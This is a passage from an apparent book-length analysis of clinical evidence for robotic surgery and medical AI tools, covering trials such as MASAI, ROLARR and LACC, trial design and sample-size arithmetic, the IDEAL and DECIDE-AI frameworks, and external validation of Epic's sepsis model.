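The main reply is that many weak studies do not add up to a strong one. ECRI's *The da Vinci Surgical Robot and the Importance of Iterative Evidence Review* describes how the organization, which evaluates medical technology for hospitals, handled the growing literature. In 2018 ECRI published three assessments of robotic bowel and gynecologic surgery, all of which called the evidence inconclusive. In 2023 it looked again and found some likely benefits, such as shorter stays and fewer conversions, but with low confidence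 because the reviews it used included few randomized trials. ECRI seems right to count observational evidence without treating its volume as a substitute for quality.

Registry studies and randomized trials of rectal surgery can give very different results. *Lower conversion rate with robotic assisted rectal resections compared with conventional laparoscopy* used Norwegian national registry data on 1,284 patients. Surgeons converted 2.1% of robotic operations and 9.6% of laparoscopic ones to open surgery, and after adjustment the odds of conversion were 78% lower with the robot. In the randomized trial ROLARR, the odds were 39% lower, and that difference could have been due to chance. Norwegian surgeons may have been more experienced with the robot, or they may have chosen it for patients who were easier to operate on in ways the registry did not record, and the registry data alone cannot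 distinguish between these explanations.

Anyone who wants to give routine data more weight also has to accept its unfavorable findings. Observational Medicare studies linked robotic gallbladder removal to more bile duct injuries, and another observational study linked keyhole surgery to deaths from cervical cancer. Trials of a few hundred patients would probably have missed the increase in bile duct injuries. Routine data can also show whether trial results hold up in ordinary hospitals, but it is much less reliable for showing that the robot is modestly better, which is the kind of claim that usually decides a purchase.

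A simpler answer to the complaint that trials are small is to run larger ones. REAL enrolled more than twice as many patients as ROLARR and selected its surgeons more strictly. It produced the most favorable cancer result yet for robotic surgery, so better trials can benefit manufacturers as well as patients.

### Designs that allow for surgeons' skill

In most surgical trials, including ROLARR, each surgeon performs both operations, so differences in talent between surgeons don't distort the comparison. But hardly any surgeons are equally good at both, which usually puts the new operation at a disadvantage.

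An expertise-based trial randomly assigns each patient to a surgeon who specializes in one technique. P. J. Devereaux and colleagues argued for this design in 2005. Surgeons perform the operation they know best and believe in, so they are more willing to take part and less likely to switch a patient to the other technique.

Such a trial needs many surgeons, and the reason is statistical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surgeons' continence rates vary with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 5 percentage points, whichever technique they use. If each side of the trial has *k* surgeons with equal caseloads, the typical gap between the sides that comes only from differences in talent is:

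gap = 5 × √(2/*k*) percentage points

With one surgeon on each side, as in the Brisbane trial, the gap is about 7 points however many patients they treat. With 20 surgeons on each side, it falls to about 1.6 points. The Brisbane trial was in effect an expertise-based trial with the fewest possible experts, one of whom had much more experience than the other.

Even a large expertise-based trial leaves some doubt, because surgeons are not randomly assigned to a technique, and those who specialize in the robot may be younger or work at richer hospitals. The result also applies to patients who can choose between two experts, whereas a hospital whose laparoscopic surgeons are about to take up the robot needs to know what will happen to patients while those surgeons learn. A trial like ROLARR is more useful for that, provided it records each surgeon's experience as the operations go on. For prostate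 surgery, Murphy suggested using a surgeon with thousands of operations by both methods. That would be a very clean comparison, but it would show little about other surgeons.

### What early adoption gained and cost

Some patients benefited because hospitals did not wait for trials. Men who had robotic instead of open prostate removal lost less blood and went home sooner, apparently without worse function. Medical Xpress (2016) quotes a comment on the Brisbane results that equivalence "should also be seen as positive", because it shows that the new technique has preserved what the old one achieved. That is right for a man who would pay the same for either operation, but it is less persuasive for a health system that has to pay more for the robot.

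REAL also depended on earlier adoption, because its surgeons had to get past their learning curves on other patients before they could join. If every hospital had waited for trial evidence before adopting robotic surgery, no surgeon would have been experienced enough to take part. The extra cost of the robot may be worth paying for rectal cancer surgery. Silva-Vaz and colleagues cite ROBOCOSTES, a Spanish study in which robotic rectal surgery cost about €920 more per patient but improved quality of life enough for the researchers to judge it cost-effective.

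The worst harm from adopting keyhole surgery early was in cervical cancer. If the LACC trial's result holds for ordinary hospitals, then for every 100 women who had keyhole instead of open surgery, about ten more relapsed or died within four and a half years. Women who had keyhole surgery recovered faster from the operation, but hardly any of them would have chosen it if they had known about the added risk.

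Surgeons could have seen that the stakes differed from one operation to another, even though they could not have predicted this result. Prostate and rectal cancer were hard to treat laparoscopically, so a machine that made the work easier could plausibly have helped. For cervical cancer, open surgery already kept nearly all the women who had it in LACC free of disease. These patients had little to gain from the new operation beyond comfort and much to lose, which was a good reason to offer it only within a trial until survival data came in.

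## What trials of medical AI have shown

Software for reading mammograms spread through American radiology much as the robot spread through surgery, with buyers and insurers accepting it well before there was evidence to support it. Trials of newer AI have come sooner, and researchers have already run dozens, including one with more than 100,000 women. Most measured what the software detected or how much time it saved, and only a few measured patients' health.

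### Mammography software from 1998 to 2015

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998, after promising studies on stored images. The program marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. Medicare and many private insurers began paying extra for it, and about 10% of US mammography facilities had it within three years.

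Joshua Fenton, of the University of California, Davis, led a study of 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Six of the seven used it on every mammogram. The table shows the results at the seven adopting facilities.

| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Callbacks | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |

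With computer-aided detection (CAD) software, radiologists called back about 31 more women per 1,000 and found almost no additional cancers. When the results came out in 2007, Fenton said it was unfortunate that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

False marks are the likely reason. In a made-up example, suppose a program marks 90% of cancers and 30% of healthy mammograms. If four mammograms in 1,000 show cancer, the radiologist sees about 300 false marks and three or four true ones. The radiologist would have found most of those cancers without the program, and each false mark could lead the radiologist to call back a healthy woman.

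Fenton's study could have missed a moderate benefit, because only 156 women at the seven facilities had cancer after they adopted the software. The share of cancers that radiologists caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which chance could explain. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study in which the software helped single readers catch more cancers with only a small rise in callbacks. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomized trial of 31,057 women in which one reader with the software found nearly as many cancers as two readers without it.

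So the software may have been a reasonable substitute for a second reader. But most American facilities had only one reader and added the software to help that reader. By 2015 this was routine in American screening. That year a much larger study by Constance Lehman and colleagues, this time of digital mammograms, again found no gain in accuracy from adding the software.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

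Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace many of the second readings. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms, and one read the rest.

In the trial's early results, radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The first is a process outcome and the second is an accuracy outcome. The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was closer to patients' health. Interval cancers are found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly.

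Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
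|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial whose margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly met the margin. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an achieved reduction, but chance could easily explain it. The safer reading is that AI removed nearly half the reading work without a large increase in missed cancers, which is valuable for a country short of radiologists.

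The extra cancers are harder to interpret. By a rough calculation from the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups should have had about the same number of dangerous cancers, so most of the extra ones either would probably have been found later or were probably overdiagnosis, meaning real disease that would never have troubled the patient.

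The next round of screening could help show whether AI found cancers early. If it did, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group that time. Reassuringly, AI raised sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which are still confined to where they began and are more often harmless.

This result may not apply to American hospitals, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. AI has no second reading to replace there, so any benefit would have to come from better detection. MASAI did not compare one radiologist using AI with one working alone, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

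### Advice in primary care

The first large study of AI Consult, the language model tool in Kenya's Penda clinics, covered about 40,000 patient visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025). Reviewers looked for those errors in the visit records, and the tool prompts clinicians to improve their records, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may be due to better record-keeping.

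The randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the patients. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of six family doctors then decided whether treatment had failed, for instance because a patient returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. The trial found no significant effect on this patient health outcome. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

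The investigators had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect of a tool that gives advice. The tool also made no clear difference to how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children. The panel judged that clinicians' responses to the tool's red alerts were unjustified in 716 of 1,000 cases, so the advice could have had much more effect.

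A British trial of a very different tool had a similar problem. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested a stethoscope whose software looks for heart failure, irregular heart rhythm and valve disease. They randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive the stethoscopes or carry on as usual. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that 96 practices with about 702,000 patients received the stethoscopes and training, and that the other 109 had about 851,000 patients.

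The trial's main outcome was a process outcome, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses. In practices with the stethoscope, this rate was 0.94 times the usual rate (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Doctors used the stethoscope less and less as the trial went on, saying that it did not fit into their work.

Patients whom doctors examined with it were 2.3 times as likely as similar patients elsewhere to receive a heart failure diagnosis, and 3.5 times as likely to receive one of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. This is weaker evidence because doctors chose whom to examine, and they may well have picked patients who were breathless or had a suspicious pulse, as the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) explains. The analysis also covered only about half of those examined, because the researchers could not link the others' records.

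In the randomized comparison, handing out AI-enabled stethoscopes did not increase diagnoses. That result matters to a health service deciding whether to buy thousands of them, because it needs to know what happens after it hands them out. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* is more hopeful, and the stethoscopes may help when doctors use them.

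### Note-writing tools

A process outcome is a fair test of software that drafts notes, because its main promised benefit is saving time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or neither.

Compared with physicians who had neither tool, Nabla users cut their time on each note by 9.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, which chance could explain. The intervals for the two products overlap a lot, so these results do not show that Nabla is better. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, which reduced both figures.

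Scores for burnout and workload improved with both products, even though DAX saved hardly any time. Writing notes may be less tiring when a draft already exists. But the physicians knew whether they had a tool, and people pleased to receive one may answer surveys more favorably. Physicians also reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* calls for longer studies at several institutions, including research on how the tools affect the quality and cost of care.

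A smaller trial in Wisconsin supports the same conclusion. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports that work exhaustion fell among clinicians with a note-writing tool, but their professional fulfillment did not change significantly.

Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes an observational study of about 1,800 users, who saved a modest amount of time and saw one more patient every two weeks. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior investigator, said the time saved was unlikely to explain all of the fall in burnout that other studies had found. A hospital that buys an AI scribe will probably not see many more patients, but the tool may keep some doctors from quitting.

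### How many trials there are, and how good

Medical AI has had far more randomized trials than the 27 that one review found for robotic surgery. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, had found 86 trials of AI by 2024. Of these, 70 (81%) reported a positive result on their main outcome.

The success rate is this high partly because of what the investigators chose to measure. Many of the trials were in gastroenterology, where the best-known use of AI is to point out possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Trials of this software usually count how many patients are found to have at least one adenoma. That is an accuracy outcome, and the software has a good chance of improving it because it marks growths for the doctor.

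Finding adenomas is a sensible surrogate outcome because removing them can prevent cancer. But most small adenomas never become cancer, and finding them leads to more removals and follow-up examinations. If the software mainly helps doctors find more small adenomas, detection can rise a lot while cancer rates barely change. Measuring the effect on cancer would take many thousands of patients and years of follow-up.

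In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) found 31 randomized trials in cardiology up to April 2026. They judged only seven to be at low risk of bias, and about two-thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year. The main outcome improved significantly in 22 trials, but it usually measured a step in care, such as the time needed to take an ultrasound image. The trials had nearly 1.7 million patients in all, but 92% of them were in the stethoscope trial.

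Ong and colleagues pooled trials of AI that reads heart images to support decisions, and found that major events such as heart attacks were 26% less common with AI (confidence interval 4% to 42%). They rated the certainty of the evidence for their pooled results as low or very low. A larger trial of this kind of software would be well worth running.

Trials are rarest for language models. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and most of the others gave the models exam questions or made-up cases. Of the 1,048, 19 were prospective randomized trials. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a review from October 2026, found ten studies, six of them randomized.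 The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all six.

Han and colleagues found 86 trials, while Abulibdeh and colleagues could link 34 FDA-authorized devices to registered trials. The first number is larger partly because trials can test software that the FDA has not authorized or that the researchers built themselves. The device trials were mostly small, with 500 participants or fewer in about three-quarters of them. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives, because investors in a start-up reward FDA clearance, while a trial after clearance costs money and might produce unfavorable results.

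### From a correct alert to a healthier patient

Accurate software helps a patient only if several other things go right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the software 20 in every 10,000 patients would suffer serious harm because their doctors caught an infection too late.

- The software correctly flags 16 of the 20.
- Clinicians act on half of those alerts, which leaves 8 patients.
- Earlier treatment prevents the harm in half of those patients, so 4 benefit.

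Software that catches 80% of cases has cut the harm by only 20%, from 2.0 to 1.6 per 1,000 patients, which means it prevents harm in 4 of every 10,000 patients. A model that caught every case would raise that number to 5, while the existing model would prevent harm in 8 if clinicians acted on every alert.

In Kenya, clinicians often followed only part of the tool's advice, and British doctors used their AI stethoscopes less over time. Such incomplete use can cancel much of the benefit of a very accurate product. Clinicians are sometimes right to ignore advice, though, since they may have information that the software lacks.

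Lack of an effective treatment has the same effect. Software that correctly predicts an incurable disease may give the patient time to plan, but it cannot change how the disease progresses. Even when a treatment exists, starting it a day earlier sometimes makes no difference.

Overdiagnosis can make an accurate result harmful. A woman with a harmless breast cancer may have unnecessary surgery and radiation, and she will probably believe that screening saved her life. In Fenton's study, in situ cancers made up 28% of the cancers found before the facilities adopted the software and 37% afterward, so the software may have been best at finding the cancers least likely to do harm.

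The benefit of medical AI is easiest to show when the software's output is used directly in treatment. Ong and colleagues include a trial of 357 patients with persistent atrial fibrillation. Doctors destroyed small areas of heart tissue to restore a normal rhythm, and when AI helped choose the areas, the condition came back less often within a year. The software did not depend on doctors responding to an alert, and the treatment already worked for many patients.

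### How many people a trial needs

A trial can look for the fall in harm from 2.0 to 1.6 per 1,000 in the invented example above, but it has to be enormous. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the risk without the tool (0.0020) and *p*₂ the risk with it (0.0016). The 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The part in square brackets comes to about 0.00359, and the squared difference is 0.00000016. The formula gives about 176,000 people per group, or 352,000 in all.

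The number falls quickly if the harm is more common or the effect is larger, as these further invented cases show.

| Harm per 1,000 without the tool | With the tool | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 176,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 23,500 |
| 20 | 16 | 17,300 |
| 200 | 160 | 1,400 |

A trial in very sick hospital patients can be quite small because many of them die or have complications. A trial of the same tool in a walk-in clinic, where these outcomes are rarer, may have to be too large to run. MASAI included about 106,000 women, but interval cancers are so rare that its results were still consistent with anything from AI preventing a third of them to slightly increasing them. In Kenya, the investigators considered extending their trial to measure hospitalizations and deaths, but decided against it because the trial might have had to be more than ten times as large.

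A trial's cost depends on how investigators collect outcomes as well as on the number of people. Phoning 100,000 patients twice is expensive, but the stethoscope trial could cover 1.55 million people because it took diagnoses from records that the practices already kept. MASAI similarly worked within an existing screening program. Health systems with good linked records can afford trials that would be too expensive elsewhere.

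Another way to save money is to follow only the patients for whom the software raises an alert. In the example, suppose it raises 500 alerts per 10,000 patients, and these include 16 of the 20 who would come to harm. The trial shows a random half of the alerts to clinicians and hides the rest. Of the alerted patients, 3.2% come to harm if the alert is hidden and 2.4% if it is shown. The trial needs about 6,700 alerted patients per group. To find them, the software has to screen about 267,000 people, but this costs almost nothing.

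Hiding an alert is uncomfortable because the alert might be correct. It is defensible while nobody knows whether the alerts help, since patients whose alerts are hidden receive the care they would have had without the software. It would be wrong once good evidence showed that the alerts help.

If the trial would still be too large, investigators have to use a more frequent outcome as a surrogate. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes how changes in notes or prescriptions are easier to link to the software, while deaths matter more but are affected by many other things. A surrogate is good enough for a note-writing tool that doesn't affect treatment, but it is a poor basis for judging a tool that gives doctors advice on which patients to send home.

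### Whether to randomize patients, clinicians or sites

Randomizing individual patients gives the most information per person, and it worked well in the MASAI trial because software can easily treat one mammogram differently from the next. It works less well for tools that advise clinicians, because clinicians apply what they learn from the tool to patients in the control group. This effect, called contamination, makes the two groups more alike.

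To avoid this, Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians, but they could not prevent it entirely. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. In 306 consultations, a patient saw clinicians from both groups. A configuration error also switched the tool on for some clinicians who were not supposed to have it, until the team noticed and fixed the error.

Contamination tends to hide a tool's benefit in a trial designed to detect one. In a non-inferiority trial, it makes it easier for a bad tool to pass, because similar results in the two groups count in the tool's favor. Contamination can also make a tool look better than it is by worsening care in the comparison group. If clinicians become less attentive after using AI, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested, they will give worse care than usual to the patients they treat without it.

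Randomizing whole sites, as in the stethoscope trial, keeps the groups well apart. The price is a much larger trial, because patients at the same site tend to resemble one another and each adds less new information. The required number grows by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

In this formula, *m* is the number of patients per cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are. If *ρ* were only 0.001, an invented value, a trial with 90 patients per clinician would have to be 9% larger. With 5,000 patients per practice, it would have to be six times as large, raising the 176,000 people per group to more than a million. In a trial with only a few large sites, one excellent hospital can also skew the result.

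Researchers can randomize time instead. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial that randomly selects, in two-week blocks, the weekdays on which AI sorts chest X-rays so that suspicious ones are reported immediately. The trial is meant to find out whether patients with lung cancer are diagnosed sooner. This design suits software that works in the background, but it would suit AI Consult badly because clinicians would remember what they had learned from it on days when it was switched off.

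A hospital that has already decided to buy a tool can still evaluate it by introducing it in stages. In the Wisconsin trial of note-writing software, researchers randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Clinicians still waiting for the tool can serve as a comparison group for those already using it. People object less because everyone eventually gets the tool, and hospitals often have to train staff in batches anyway.

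In a staged introduction, more clinicians have the tool later in the trial, so anything else that changes over time can be mistaken for an effect of the AI. If the last wave starts in spring, when flu is declining, patients will seem to do better with the tool. Researchers can adjust for these changes over time, but only if enough clinicians are still working without the tool at each stage. Once the last group starts, there is no one left to compare with, and slow effects such as cancer deaths become very hard to measure.

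### Whether models change too fast for trials

Developers can replace a language model within months, so a trial's results may describe a product that nobody uses any more. Agweyu and colleagues accept this and call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

Most of the delay in reporting their trial seems to have come after it ended. They enrolled patients for 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. They submitted the paper about four and a half months after follow-up ended, and the journal accepted it nearly six months after that. The UCLA trial ran for only two months. If the outcome shows up quickly, investigators who prepare the analysis in advance and post the results at once can report on a model while hospitals are still using it.

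Some outcomes take years to measure. The MASAI trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and reported interval cancers in January 2026. Researchers could use some of that evidence to evaluate a newer version of the AI by running it on the trial's mammograms. They now know which women developed cancer, so they could check that the new version finds at least as many of the dangerous cancers with no more false alarms. This would not show how radiologists respond to the new version, but it would be a much better test than using a set of images with no follow-up.

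The objection also assumes that the model limits the benefit. In Kenya, clinicians often did not fully follow alerts that the expert panel agreed with. British doctors used the AI stethoscope less over time because it did not fit into their work. A more accurate model would not fix either problem, so those findings will probably still apply after the software is replaced. A better model might help more by catching problems that the old one never flagged, which the review of red alerts could not measure.

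The history of mammography software gives some support to each side. Fenton's critics could have said in 2007 that the product was already out of date, and Fenton agreed that new studies might help improve it. Eight years later, Lehman and colleagues still found no gain in accuracy. A different kind of software, used in a different way, then did well in the MASAI trial. The earlier findings were correct for the old product but didn't predict how later software would perform, and it took another trial to show this.

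A trial can continue after the developer replaces the model. A hospital can randomly give the tool to half its clinicians and let the developer update it, while the other half works without it. The comparison then measures the benefit of having the tool as it changes, and researchers can check whether the benefit grows or shrinks with each version. They have to record the date of every update and include enough patients per version to detect a bad version. With monthly updates, there may be too few patients per version to detect rare harms, and the hospital would have to ask the developer to release new versions less often.

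## Testing in stages before routine use

Before a large, expensive randomized trial, cheaper tests can check basic things such as whether a program can read a hospital's records. The trial can then be used to find out whether patients do better. Surgeons worked out a sequence of this kind for new operations in 2009, nine years after the FDA cleared the da Vinci for surgery, and researchers have since adapted it for AI.

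### The IDEAL framework

IDEAL stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains why surgeons could not simply copy the way companies test drugs. An operation's results depend on the surgeon, and the technique keeps changing in its early years. Surgeons and patients also often prefer one treatment too strongly to accept random assignment. IDEAL therefore allows changes to the technique early on and puts the main comparison later. *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* outlines the stages, which run roughly as follows.

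- Stage 1, idea: a surgeon tries the operation on fewer than ten carefully chosen patients, to show that it can work at all.
- Stage 2a, development: the team operates on a few more selected patients and changes the technique as it goes.
- Stage 2b, exploration: more surgeons learn the operation and pool their results. They also try to agree on which patients a trial should include.
- Stage 3, assessment: researchers compare the operation with the existing one, usually in a randomized trial.
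- Stage 4, long-term study: registries look for rare and late problems.

The da Vinci went through these stages out of order, because hospitals were already using it routinely when the large trials began. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that only Intuitive's robots had been fully evaluated, after more than 20 years on the market. Most others had not got past stage 2b. The review suggests that competition between manufacturers leads hospitals to adopt robots before the evidence is complete.

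In 2024 an international group published a version of IDEAL for surgical robots. One of the group's leaders, Pedro Ramirez, had also led the LACC trial of cervical cancer surgery (IDEAL Collaboration, *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium*, 2024). In *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics*, Marcus, Ramirez, Khan and colleagues (2024) call for comparative studies that allow for learning curves and use standard outcomes. *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems* explains that manufacturers should also document every change to the device, so that readers of a study know which version it tested. The University of Oxford's *Key recommendations published in Nature Medicine set out guidelines* adds that researchers should consider a robot's cost and measure its environmental impact.

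Some manufacturers have used the framework. *A registry-based modified IDEAL stage 2b evaluation of urological procedures* describes a study of operations with Versius, a British robot that surgeons first used on patients in 2019. The study used a registry designed around stage 2b. But companies don't have to follow IDEAL to get their robots cleared.

### DECIDE-AI and early live use

DECIDE-AI is a checklist of what researchers should report when clinicians first use a decision-support AI system on real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups, and it focuses on usefulness, safety, human factors (how people work with the software) and preparation for a larger trial.

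*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. For one of the first items, researchers describe the disease, the patients, current practice, who will use the system and at what point in care. A reader who does not know what clinicians did before they had the software cannot judge whether it improved anything.

Under DECIDE-AI, as under IDEAL, the purpose of an early study is to find out how a tool works in its users' hands while it can still be changed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, places DECIDE-AI at IDEAL stages 1 to 2a. For a robot that contains AI, the paper recommends testing the AI separately, then in simulations, and only then on patients. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*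 explains that, for later trials, the SPIRIT-AI guideline covers the trial's plan and the CONSORT-AI guideline covers its results, including an analysis of the software's errors.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist, so it does not set a standard that a tool must meet before routine use. A team could report every item on it, including that clinicians ignored the tool, and still roll the tool out.

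IDEAL also needs one adjustment for AI. The number of patients is a fair guide to how far surgeons have got with a new operation, but developers may have trained a program on millions of stored records before any clinician has used it. *From scanner to scalpel* proposes an AI version of the framework in which a tool's stage depends instead on its risk, the variety of hospitals and scanners in its tests, the precision of the results, and whether the tests were live. These criteria are better because ten million old scans from one hospital cannot show how well a tool will work at another.

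### One sequence, with reasons to stop

The table sets out testing stages for a program that warns ward staff about serious infections. Both the program and the limits in the table are invented. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes similar steps for software that helps doctors choose heart drugs, although its list starts with building the model.

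| Stage | What goes in | Measurements | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written purpose | The patients, the users, the action that should follow an alert, and current care as the comparator | How many infections staff now catch too late | Staff already catch nearly all of them in time |
| 2. External validation | Stored records from hospitals that did not supply the training data | Sensitivity and false alarms at each hospital and in each large group of patients | Sensitivity below 80% at any hospital |
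| 3. Silent trial | Live data from the hospital that wants the tool, with the alerts hidden | The same, plus missing data, delays, and whether alerts come before staff notice the infection | A confidence interval for sensitivity that reaches below 80%, or alerts that mostly come too late |
| 4. Small supervised use | Two wards, trained staff, and a senior clinician who reviews every alert | Staff responses, workload and errors | A serious injury that the tool helped cause, or staff who ignore most correct alerts |
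| 5. Comparative study | Wards or clinicians assigned by chance to work with or without the tool | The patient outcome named at stage 1 | Harm beyond a preset margin, or too little benefit to justify the cost |
| 6. Wider use | More hospitals, a few at a time, each after a short silent trial | The same outcomes and accuracy | Results outside preset limits |

The hospital should write down its limits for stopping a test before it sees any results. A team that has spent a year on a project will tend to find reasons to accept results that fall short. Stopping need not mean abandoning the tool, since the developer can fix the fault and repeat the stage on new data.

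Most of these stages would have raised difficult questions about surgical robots. If hospitals had put the robot's purpose and comparator in writing, they would have had the 2013 argument over the right alternative to robotic hysterectomy before buying the robot. A hospital that bought its robot specifically for women who would otherwise have open surgery could have checked whether those women were the ones who had robotic surgery.

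External validation tests whether good results can be repeated elsewhere. For robotic gallbladder removal, early results from ordinary hospitals could have shown others not to rely on experts' figures, although bile duct injuries are so rare that measuring how often they happen takes thousands of operations.

Surgery has no real equivalent of a silent trial, because a robot cannot operate in the background. The nearest thing is practice on simulators, animals and cadavers. Practice can expose a mechanical fault, such as the one that kept the da Vinci prototype's instruments from engaging, but it cannot show how an operation affects a patient's cancer. AI has a big advantage because a hospital can test a program on thousands of its own patients without putting any of them at risk.

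Small supervised use, with a rule for when supervision may end, might have protected Fred Taylor, whose surgeon operated unsupervised after two robotic operations. The comparative stage would have caught the most serious failure, the extra relapses and deaths after keyhole surgery for cervical cancer, but only if the trial had measured survival for several years rather than ending at 30 days. Gradual expansion would have limited robotic gallbladder surgery to fewer surgeons, so that more of them got past the dangerous early cases.

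### Epic's sepsis model and the case for local testing

Hundreds of US hospitals installed the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which the company released in 2018. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct alerts against false ones. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who will not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 1 is perfect.

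Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on tests at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual outside results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

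One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection, so the model's measured accuracy could partly reflect what doctors already knew.

To address the criticisms, Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on records of its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Epic had told them in a video meeting that its own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the outside results were about as good as the company's or better. The new version beat the old one at every site, though results still differed a lot between sites.

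| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody would have noticed without a local test. The bottom row also matters because the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a reliable score, which it cannot do in the first hour without a blood count. By a rough calculation that includes these patients, the score that catches 60% of the cases studied at Michigan catches only about 42% of all its sepsis cases.

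The model did better where more infections began outside the hospital, and worse at the two referral centers, whose patients had more complicated illnesses. Figures from one kind of hospital may therefore be misleading for another, even if the developer reports them honestly.

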